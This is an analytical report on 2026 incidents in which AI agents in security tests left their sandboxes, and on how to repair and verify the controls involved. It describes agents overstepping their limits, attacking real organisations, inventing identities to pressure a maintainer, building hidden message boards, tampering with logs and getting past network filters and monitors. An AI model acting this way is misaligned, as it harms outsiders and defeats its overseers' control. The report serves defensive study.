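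The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary alarms also flag the model's legitimate work. This makes detection harder, but a test that is supposed to be offline should produce no traffic to public addresses, and a monitor could have checked for such traffic without judging whether an attack was legitimate.

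### AISI: internet access by choice

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). The runs were not independent, which weakens this comparison. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

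In the most serious incident, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. According to Lu and Bengio, the project's name resembled that of the simulated target, and the agent inferred that compromising it could help with the assigned attack. The agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

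AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. The team stopped every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for about three days, because AISI was not monitoring the tests as they ran.

AISI blames the agents' persistence, a hard task and its own choices. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Open internet access is the clearest root cause, because the agents could not have contacted the maintainer without it. AISI could have allowed connections only to the sites that supplied the tools. A scan for misconfigured networks would not have found the problem, because the network was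 working as AISI intended.

### "You have no internet access"

Anthropic argued in July that its false statement to the models had led them, arguably reasonably, to treat real systems as simulated. This explanation best fits the research model, which tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica and then attacked its neighbour. When researchers replayed the point where the model had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that called the systems real raised this rate to 100%, and adding one that called them simulated lowered it to zero.

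The explanation fits Opus 4.7 badly, because its reasoning described the company as real and it attacked anyway. Researchers replayed its decision with different evidence added:

| Added to the transcript | Attempts in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% |
| A record showing a business registered years ago | about 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | about 23% |
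| A note from the test's operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 responded to being told it lacked permission, but not to more evidence that the target was real. Even the 23% consisted mostly of reading pages and data.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. When it was about to commit to the package plan, stronger evidence of a real network made it acknowledge more often that the target might be real, from about 11% of attempts to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time either way. When a tool output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

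AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so a false claim about the connection is unlikely to explain what Mythos 5 did there. AISI still can't say to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional test.

The false statement is probably a contributing factor in most of these incidents and perhaps a root cause of the research model's. Running the same exercises from the beginning without the statement would settle the question, but Anthropic's experiments mostly alter saved transcripts in which the model has already read it.

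There is better evidence about the missing limit on scope. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were out of bounds. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the named hosts were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of attempts if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. A sentence at the start of a run lasting thousands of actions might have had much less effect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though many had written that it was out of scope.

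Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to dismiss evidence that it has internet access.

### Tasks the model could not finish

Most of these models went outside the exercise after running out of ways to complete it, whether the boundary was broken, missing or deliberately open. The research model's target had been switched off, Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target, and Opus 4.7 had tried about 1,800 actions against its intended target. Some of AISI's agents had a prompt that made the task look impossible. OpenAI's agents concentrated on tasks that no model had solved.

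Anthropic tested instructions that offered the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. When replayed from the point where its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns in every attempt. When replayed from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of attempts, so the command worked better before the model had started looking for another way out. Such a command would not have prevented everything at AISI, where agents in some runs acted against outsiders even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

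## Turning causes into repairs and checking that they hold

Testers could repair a test like Anthropic's by adding a command for ending a broken task. They could also check beforehand that the model can solve each task, which is among the measures Anthropic has described since, according to Raftari. They could close the network, or have a monitor stop any run that contacts a public address. These repairs differ in how much has to go right when the agent is about to do harm. Nothing does if the agent can't reach anything that could cause the harm, but if an instruction is the only protection, the model has to remember it, see that it applies and follow it.

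### Five kinds of repair

The table lists the repairs from most to least reliable.

| Repair | What has to go right at the time | Causes it suits | At the dental firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Nothing | Wrong targets, secrets in folders, tasks nobody can solve | The tests use a database of made-up patients |
| Narrow the authority | The service enforces the limit | Over-broad credentials, unchecked authority | The agent can build a package but can't publish it |
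| Add an outside check | The check recognises the harmful action | High-impact steps that the job requires, planted instructions | A scan refuses any package that contains a key |
| Warn the agent | The model reads the warning and acts on it | Hazards the agent can't see | The build tool reports that the package contains a key that strangers could use |
| Instruct the agent | The model remembers the rule and applies it to this case | Unclear tasks, missing limits on scope | The standing instructions forbid publishing keys |

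The order is a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the repair addresses a condition that contributed to the harm. The repairs in the top rows may also be unavailable. If an agent's job includes deleting cloud servers, for example, its owner may have to rely on an outside check, such as a delay before each deletion takes effect. The firm can also combine repairs. It could add an instruction on Monday morning and keep it after the test database is ready.

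Only the model's developer can repair a failure by training the model differently. This can make harmful choices rarer for every customer at once, but each customer still needs protection against the ones that remain.

### How the repairs did in replications

Wang and colleagues tested versions of all five repairs, though not side by side on the same incidents. They tested the first repair using matched controls that lacked only the hazard, and the models almost never caused harm in those controls.

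Their rebuild of the first step of the Hugging Face incident allows a rough comparison between the top and bottom of the table. They ran 70 agents in separate containers and made the task impossible for half of them by giving another agent a key they needed. A configuration line mentioned a message board that nobody had assigned to the agents. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests on the board. When the line named a read-only copy of the site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

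In another run, the prompt forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The rule was a poor substitute for leaving the board out of the configuration. The run doesn't show that the rule backfired, because it also included a sentence about scoring, which may have added pressure.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from incident reports and vendors' fixes. They then wrote variants for 25 of the 62 defended replications, in which the agent could do the same harm in a different form. These are the totals for all five models:

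| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions after the form changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Tool-layer checks are rules in the software around the model, such as lists of permitted addresses, spending caps and narrow credentials. They worked well until the form of the action changed. In one case, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed the same balances in an attachment. When the form changed, the 28% rate was about as high as the rate with no defence, although the two figures cover different incidents.

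The checks that failed this way recognised an action by its appearance. A credential that can't open the production database avoids this weakness because the database refuses it however the agent words the request. But the researchers count narrow credentials and lists of forbidden actions together, so their figures can't show that narrowing an agent's authority works better.

Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and uses this to decide where the data may go. Putting a balance in an attachment doesn't change its origin, which probably explains why the variants did little against this defence. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused any harm under it. Data-flow tracking would have suited EchoLeak, where private text left through a channel that Copilot used for ordinary content. It would not have protected the Replit database, because the agent deleted it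 without sending data anywhere.

Requiring user confirmation also prevented all the harm, but the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for. A real user may be less careful, as when Alexey Grigorev let his agent run the command that deleted his course platform. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. The researchers think the model probably waited at the confirmation step, or the simulated user declined something the task needed.

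The other four models finished 63% to 81% of their tasks with confirmation and 51% to 66% without a defence. These figures pool different tasks, so they don't show that confirmation helps agents work. They suggest that the large loss was specific to GPT-5.6-luna, so a firm should measure the loss with its own model before rejecting the defence.

The effect of warnings varied most between models. Wang and colleagues tested warnings on incidents that each model had often repeated. Without a warning, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. A note naming the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but left it as high as 62% for the other models. Repeating the rule in the user's message helped a little, leaving harm at 67% to 80%, compared with 83% to 98% for a neutral note of the same length.

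Instructions worked better when they specified what to do. Some replications contained a safe way to finish the task, such as a command that runs the tests on a temporary database. When the task description left this out, agents caused harm in 67% to 100% of sessions. Including it cut the rate to between 17% and 60%, which was about as effective as the warning for most models. So the dental firm's instruction would probably work better if it named the command that builds a package without the settings file.

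Instructions also become less effective as a session goes on. Anthropic's reminder about scope worked much less well a few turns after Mythos 5 had read it, and IT Brief reports that OpenAI found the same tendency in long runs of one of its models. OpenAI changed the model's training as a result and also began to monitor the direction of whole sessions, so that it can pause a model that seems to be working around a limit through a series of permitted steps.

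### The failed repair of July 2026

After its agents took over Artifactory, its package service, OpenAI first responded with measures from the upper half of the table. On 5 July it took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, it removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked known vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of request agents could send. OpenAI records three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, all of which failed.

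OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through another weakness in the rebuilt service, which had been online for less than two days.

The repair had closed the known routes, but the three refusals on 6 July were evidence only about the requests someone had tried. The service could still reach the internet, so another unknown flaw in it could let the agents out. The tests still contained the tasks that no model had solved, so the agents had the same reason as before to look for such a flaw.

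The message board came back in a similar way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding Artifactory cleared the board as a side effect. The response leaders did not know the board existed, so they had no reason to plan a repair to keep agents from communicating through the service. By 16:01 on 8 July, agents had a new board that used a different feature of the same service.

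An instance repair closes the particular weakness behind an incident. A class repair removes the condition that would let other weaknesses of the same kind cause the same harm. The repairer has to decide how wide the class is, and for Artifactory there were at least three choices:

| Width of the repair | What it would have changed | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The known flaw | Agents can't repeat the June takeover | Another flaw in the same service |
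| The package service | It has no connection to the internet | Another service that sandboxes can reach |
| Every supporting service | Nothing that a sandbox can reach has a route to the internet | Someone adds such a route later, or misses one |

OpenAI began a wider repair only after it had linked its agents to Hugging Face. From 20 July it required research workloads to run in small virtual machines and at first denied them all outbound access. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, and later removed the service from that environment.

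The widest class was already worth considering, because two supporting services had given agents unintended access to outside sites within one day. On 26 May, agents had also used a separate service, meant to give some workloads access to web pages under central controls, to write to Hugging Face with other people's tokens. OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion.

A wide repair also takes longer, because someone has to list every service a sandbox can reach, then find out what each of those can reach. A company that can't finish the list quickly can still close every connection and reopen them one at a time, as OpenAI did in late July.

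### OpenAI's corrective plan

OpenAI's August report set out a plan in four parts.

| Part | Main measures | July conditions it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | High-risk runs get no direct or indirect internet access, and each has two separate layers of network isolation; OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces supporting services | The package service's outside connection |
| Monitoring | Software reads the models' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and alerts security and research staff | Weak monitoring of research runs |
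| Alignment | Training discourages cheating and unauthorised access, with set thresholds for intervening in a run | Shortcuts that earlier training had rewarded |
| Incident response | Defined triggers for escalation, and named teams with the right to pause activity or approve a restart | The June finding that never reached the leaders, and the restart of 7 July |

Under the new monitoring rule, OpenAI expects staff who receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, before this rule, on-call staff had let the test continue after tracing an alert to it. OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

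OpenAI wants the layers to be independent, so that a single failure isn't enough to allow an escape. This is sounder than relying on one very strong sandbox, but two controls are independent only if they don't share a weak point. Two firewalls that let the same kind of traffic through, for example, would stop that traffic no better than one.

The plan has no measure for unsolvable tasks, although according to the August post, the agents' refusal to give up on them is a key driver of the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult, at the scale of its training, to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Giving agents a safe way to give up would take less work than checking every task, and Anthropic's experiments suggest it works best when offered before the agent starts looking for a workaround.

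Companies rarely accept much delay for repairs like these, but OpenAI accepted some. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in late August that the company was holding back a training run while it put stronger controls in place.

### The recurrence of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in a training task that OpenAI meant to run offline used a gap in the company's network filtering to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

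The first assumption was wrong. The second seems to have held, because a person acknowledged an alert. But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, which was five times as long as the plan allowed if the 30-minute rule applied to this alert. A failed automatic stop can do more damage than having no automatic stop, because a reviewer who sees the run continue may conclude that the alert was minor.

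The containment failure belongs to the widest class in the July table. The gap was in a supporting network service that could reach the outside, a danger the August plan had described correctly. After the incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, although it had already promised two layers of isolation for high-risk work in that plan. Perhaps the August measures had not yet reached this run, since OpenAI described many of them as under way, or perhaps they covered the run but not this kind of traffic. In the first case, OpenAI needs to finish the roll-out before it trains, and in the second, it needs a better list of the ways traffic can get out.

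The alignment part did not prevent the behaviour either, although OpenAI said that its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". A penalty can make a behaviour rarer without ruling it out in any one run. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

The agent's reason for looking also resembled the one in July. It began testing its network access after its search tool returned unrelated results and its other attempts to find the answer failed. A safe way to give up, which the plan lacked, might have helped here.

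But the plan seems to have improved the response. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' first internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, and by then they had broken into another company. In September, staff stopped the run within hours of the alert. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) calls the September incident less severe than earlier ones. The lower severity was partly luck, because an agent with a more dangerous task might have used the same gap.

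OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teaming could reveal other routes of the same kind that a check of this one fix would miss. These are better conditions for restarting than OpenAI appears to have had on 7 July.

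Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the pause to separate events in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing those events, so they may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI itself attributed the pause to the network gap, and repairing the network filtering for offline runs would not fix the behaviour of agents that are allowed online. OpenAI also told Condon's agency, AP, that it expects to "hit pause" again, so it doesn't regard its plan as finished.

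### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is one that a repair has to pass before anyone records the cause as fixed. Investigators can write the tests while they still have the rebuilt incident, and a good set has four parts:

1. Rerun the incident with the repair in place.
2. Vary the incident, so that the harm could happen in another form.
3. Check the control, meaning that the ordinary task still works and that the safeguard is what prevented the harm.
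4. Name an owner and a date.

The rerun can start with a script that takes the unsafe action, like those Wang and colleagues use to check their replications. At the dental firm, the script would upload the whole project folder every time. If the release system refuses the package, the scan has stopped the known mistake whatever model the firm uses. Warnings and instructions don't affect a script, so the firm has to test them by running the model many times. Even after 60 harmless sessions, the harm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Repairs near the top of the first table are therefore easier to verify as well as more reliable.

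The firm could vary the incident by hiding the key in a compressed file, renaming the settings file or using a different model. Someone other than the author of the repair should choose the variants, because the author is likely to test the forms the repair already covers. OpenAI has built tests from deployment incidents and, according to IT Brief, considers tests more useful when they match the environments and long sessions of real use. A varied test of the July repair would have let testers attack the rebuilt service by any route, on a network with no real connection to the outside. The agents found a new route in less than two days, so such a test might well have found one first.

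The control check catches a repair that works only by blocking everything. If the scan also refuses harmless packages, the dental developers will probably switch it off. The firm should also remove the repair from the spare copy and confirm that the harm returns, because the rerun may have passed for some other reason.

Alarms and automatic stops need to be tested separately. OpenAI's plan includes automated probes that test whether its controls work. A harmless forbidden request, sent regularly from inside each training environment, could test the block, the alert and the stop together. But the probe would have to try each kind of traffic, because in September the block would have stopped a request to an ordinary website and the probe would have missed the gap. Raftari argues that testers should keep verifying the boundary while the agent runs, and should restore access only on evidence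 that the repair works. He offers these as proposals for further testing, but the September gap is a good argument for continued verification, as is the July restart for waiting for evidence before restoring access.

The owner should be a named person who can change the condition and refuse a restart. The date should cover both the repair and the next test, because a new model or a new harness version can undo a repair that depends on the agent's behaviour. Retesting need not be expensive. Wang and colleagues report that auditing one model with their replications cost between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model. At the dental firm, the manager might own the move to a test database, due by the end of the month, and the agent would publish nothing until the reckless script had failed to leak a working key.

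## Trust assumptions that failed across the incidents

Acceptance tests show whether a repair holds for a past incident. To find weak points before the next one, the dental firm's manager would want to know which failures are common and what the affected organisations had trusted without checking.

### How often each cause appears

Wang and colleagues gave each of 199 eligible incidents one root cause.

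| Root cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction (planted text) | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach (leaving the task's scope to reach a goal) | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | 25 | 23 |
| Untrusted component | 21 | 9, together with the last row |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 7 |
| Fabrication, failed recovery, manipulation | 9 | Counted above |

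Planted text is the largest category in the first column, at 41% of incidents, but is almost absent from the second, where wrong targets and unchecked authority make up 61%. Sixty-two of the 72 harmful incidents had no attacker. The columns differ because the 199 incidents come from several kinds of source, including 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products. Security researchers look for attacks, and few would publish a staged accident.

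Planted text may be a greater danger than the incident counts suggest, because an owner usually notices a deleted database quickly but may never find out about a theft by planted text. Data loss accounts for 32 of the 72 harmful incidents and data disclosure for 10, and part of that gap is probably because disclosure is harder to notice.

The catalogue also over-represents companies that disclose incidents. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, including incidents from the two companies' own tests, while Google's appear in 22. Wang and colleagues think these counts follow the size and openness of each user base, so a vendor that disclosed nothing would look safer than it is. Coding agents account for 67 incidents, perhaps because programmers often write about their accidents in public. The catalogue leaves out thefts like the one at Salesloft because no agent chose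 the harmful action.

The number of incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while the number with one rose from 50 to 59. More people used agents in 2026 and vendors disclosed more, so the rise isn't evidence that agents became more careless. Small differences between causes also mean little, because a model that relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the first labels chose the same root cause for 55. The share of incidents without an attacker depends on who collects them. It is 45% in Wang and colleagues' set but 19% in the Agent Incident Registry, another catalogue they cite, where 92 of 487 records are safety failures without an adversary.

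### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a much narrower rule, listing 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It scores each case for overreach and deception. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection. This rule would exclude an agent that deletes the wrong database in good faith, and so would exclude most of the accidents in the larger catalogue.

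METR took 18 of its cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes with its models. Three came from OpenAI's blog, and companies shared two anonymously. Anthropic accounts for nearly half the set, probably more because of what it discloses than because of how its models behave.

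Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception, but in these cases no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. Selection weakens this conclusion, because a case in which the agent hid its tracks well would be unlikely to reach the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. It collected the cases for a report covering February and March 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the intrusion provided similar evidence. OpenAI found that its models had tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, and that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

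Neither set gives a failure rate, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. The larger catalogue is a better guide for a firm like the dental company, and METR's set is more useful to a laboratory that tests new models.

### Six assumptions

Trust assumptions are what the people around an agent had relied on, while cause labels describe what the agent did. Failures with different cause labels can stem from the same assumption, and some of the failures below involved no agent.

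| Assumption | Where it failed | What would have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| An internal service is inside the boundary | OpenAI's package service, Artifactory | A test of what the service itself can reach |
| Whoever holds a credential is its owner | Salesloft Drift's tokens | A second condition, such as the sender's address |
| An approved component stays the same | Trivy's version tags | Comparing the file's hash at every use |
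| Content is only data | EchoLeak and Cline's sorting agent | Tracking where text and data came from |
| A stated rule is a barrier | Replit's code freeze | A database that refuses changes during the freeze |
| Separate controls fail separately | Anthropic's model and the monitor that read its reasoning | A search for one event that defeats both |

Most of these assumptions were already suspect fifty years ago. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for shared computers. It presents them as warnings, so a design that violates one deserves a second look but isn't necessarily wrong.

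### Inside the network, and holding the key

One of the 1975 principles, "least common mechanism", is to minimise the components that users share and depend on, because any of them may carry information between users. Artifactory was a shared component that carried the agents' requests to the internet and their messages between sandboxes.

Zero-trust design, a newer answer to the same problem, checks the identity and permission behind every request, even those from inside the network. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, checking every access to every object. Zero trust would have helped Hugging Face, where servers that processed strangers' datasets could reach internal networks. It would have helped OpenAI less, because the agents had permission to fetch packages and the flaws were in the service that handled their requests.

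The 1975 paper also defines a "capability", an unforgeable ticket accepted as proof that whoever presents it may use the object it names. Many access tokens today work in much the same way. But an unforgeable ticket may still be easy to copy, and Salesforce accepted Drift's stolen tokens because they were genuine.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend requiring two keys instead of one and putting different people or programs in charge of them, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the system. For an access token, the second key could be an approved address or a private key locked in a chip, as long as a thief can't easily get it along with the token.

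### Components and content

Software often remembers a user's approval of a component. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of remembering the result of an authority check to save time, since the authority may change. A component may also change after approval, as Trivy's did when the attacker moved its version tags. Pinning a component to a hash catches such a change, but not code that was malicious from the start.

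In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described altering a compiler, the program that turns source code into a program a computer can run. The altered compiler built a secret password into the login program. It also added the same alteration to any new compiler it built, so Thompson could remove every trace from the source code. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code.

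The LiteLLM attack was easier to detect, since comparing the packages with the clean source code would expose it. Trivy 0.69.4 was closer to Thompson's case because it came out of the project's own release process.

Thompson's moral was that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. The dental firm can't realistically write all its own software, including its operating system, so a more practical response is to assume that some component will turn out to be malicious and limit what it can reach. LiteLLM now does this by running scans in a separate environment from its releases.

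Treating content as harmless data caused security failures in ordinary software long before language models existed. Hugging Face's dataset processing had this older kind of flaw, because text in a dataset's settings could run as code. Programmers can fix the flaw in ordinary software, but in a language model they can only limit what happens after the model reads malicious text.

Some computers of the 1970s already had such limits. Saltzer and Schroeder describe one of them, ADEPT, which recorded the secrecy level of everything that went into a file and gave the file the highest of those levels. A summary of a secret document was therefore secret whatever its wording. Data-flow tracking for agents uses a similar idea. In replications by Wang and colleagues, it held up better than text labels or tool-layer checks when attacks changed form. But if one private line marks a whole file as private,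 an agent that reads its user's mail may soon be unable to send anything to anyone.

### Rules as barriers

In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish mechanisms that prevent mistakes from mechanisms that protect. They write that a guard users could deliberately bypass may be essential against slips but has little value against a systematic attack. An instruction in a prompt is the first kind of mechanism. Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was such an instruction, and so was the rule against messaging that most agents without a key broke when Wang and colleagues recreated the Hugging Face case.

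An Infosecurity Magazine opinion article on the Hugging Face intrusion cites 2025 METR research in which telling a model not to cheat had negligible effect. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder worked better, at least just after the model had read it. It is reasonable to include such a rule, but unwise to count it as a barrier.

### When two controls fail together

Suppose a sandbox has a network filter and a monitor that stops any run whose traffic gets past the filter. Each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of runs, or 0.01%. Now suppose half of each control's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mistake in a settings file that both read. That cause alone defeats the pair in 0.5% of runs. For a failure rate *p* and a shared fraction *β*, the chance that both fail is approximately

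$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.005 + 0.005^2 \approx 0.5\%$$

In 10,000 runs, the company should expect about 50 failures of both controls, where the independent estimate was one. It might respond by adding a third control, but the table shows how little that helps if the shared cause disables the new control too:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two controls both fail | Three controls all fail |
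|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

The third control cuts the risk a hundredfold if the controls fail independently, but barely reduces it if half the failures have a shared cause. In that case, the company would do better to look for the cause.

The percentages are illustrative, and few organisations could measure the shared fraction for their own controls. An investigator can still look for single events that would defeat two controls at once, such as a stolen credential, the loss of a machine, a weekend, or a supplier's mistake.

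OpenAI relied on one package service to keep agents both off the internet and apart from one another. In the Mythos 5 case, the written reasoning that a live network was part of the exercise probably misled Anthropic's monitor too. Another failed assumption was that safeguards could be trusted when they ran inside the agent they were meant to restrain.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their research. They had models from different vendors check one another's work, then used ordinary code to decide whether harm had occurred, so an error common to every vendor's models could not change that decision.

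Charles Perrow's normal accident theory gives another reason to be careful about adding controls. PocketOS lost its data and backups too quickly for anyone to step in, an example of the tight coupling that concerned Perrow. Railway's deletion delay and a waiting period for new packages both loosen that coupling.

Each added security control can interact with the rest of the system. By LiteLLM's own account, the attacker got the project's publishing credentials through its vulnerability scanner. Before adding a control, a firm should check what access the control needs and what would happen if someone took it over.

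### Old failures, or a new kind of intruder?

People who study these incidents disagree about how much is new. Some see familiar security failures happening faster, and conclude that organisations should properly apply the practices they already know. Others argue that a system that finds its own routes to a goal invalidates the older threat model, the account of who might attack, why and with what resources.

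In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had e-mail, files and a command line. Kodathala classified seven of the study's 11 cases as failures of identity or authorisation. He built a tool that checks both, so he had a reason to see such failures, but accidents like the deletions at Replit and PocketOS have similar causes.

METR (2026) reports that in March a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page in an app written largely by AI. A flaw silently switched off the login check, and someone stole a key for METR's account with public models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default, because mistakes then tend to lock people out, which gets noticed, instead of letting people in unnoticed.

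*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Even least privilege is not always applied, however. PocketOS's token, for example, had unrestricted permissions.

Any safeguard that depends on an intruder's patience weakens when the intruder is a program, because a program can make attempts much faster. Saltzer and Schroeder use the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. A person who tries one every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

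The evidence for the second view is mostly from July 2026. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. It advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction or follow one path at a time. Infosecurity Magazine argues that the agents chose Hugging Face as a shortcut to something else, and suggests adding "unspecified AI agents" to the list of possible adversaries.

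The intruders in the other test incidents had equally odd reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company because the company's name was almost the same as a fictional target's. A security adviser considering who might want to break into that company would not have anticipated this.

OpenAI's report can be quoted as evidence that the threat was new, but it also states that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. This concession is perhaps the more credible part, because a company whose controls failed has some interest in stressing how new the threat was.

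The older model did allow for insiders. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Their distinction between mistakes and attacks fits agents less well, because it assumes that careful design can make accidental bypasses of a guard as rare as anyone likes, so that only an attacker will keep looking for a way around. The PocketOS agent had no harmful goal, yet it searched unrelated files until it found a token that worked. OpenAI's agents tried one route after another to finish a test. Designers therefore have to put some software that has no harmful goal behind the kind of barrier they used to reserve for attackers.

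Goal overreach caused 10 of the 72 harmful incidents in the catalogue, while wrong targets and unchecked authority caused 44. Most firms that use agents would therefore gain more from separate databases and narrower tokens than from a new threat model. But goal overreach caused 21 of the 30 incidents from vendors' own evaluations, so a laboratory that tests new models should treat its own agents as possible intruders when designing the tests.

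The two views recommend many of the same repairs, since the agents exploited an ordinary weakness on every route they took in July. They differ over which weaknesses are urgent. Under the older view, the Modal customer whose application became the agents' base could reasonably have left it poorly protected, as long as it held nothing valuable. Under the newer view, an attacker has reason to take over any application that can run a stranger's commands, even if it holds nothing valuable, so its owner should protect it or switch it off.
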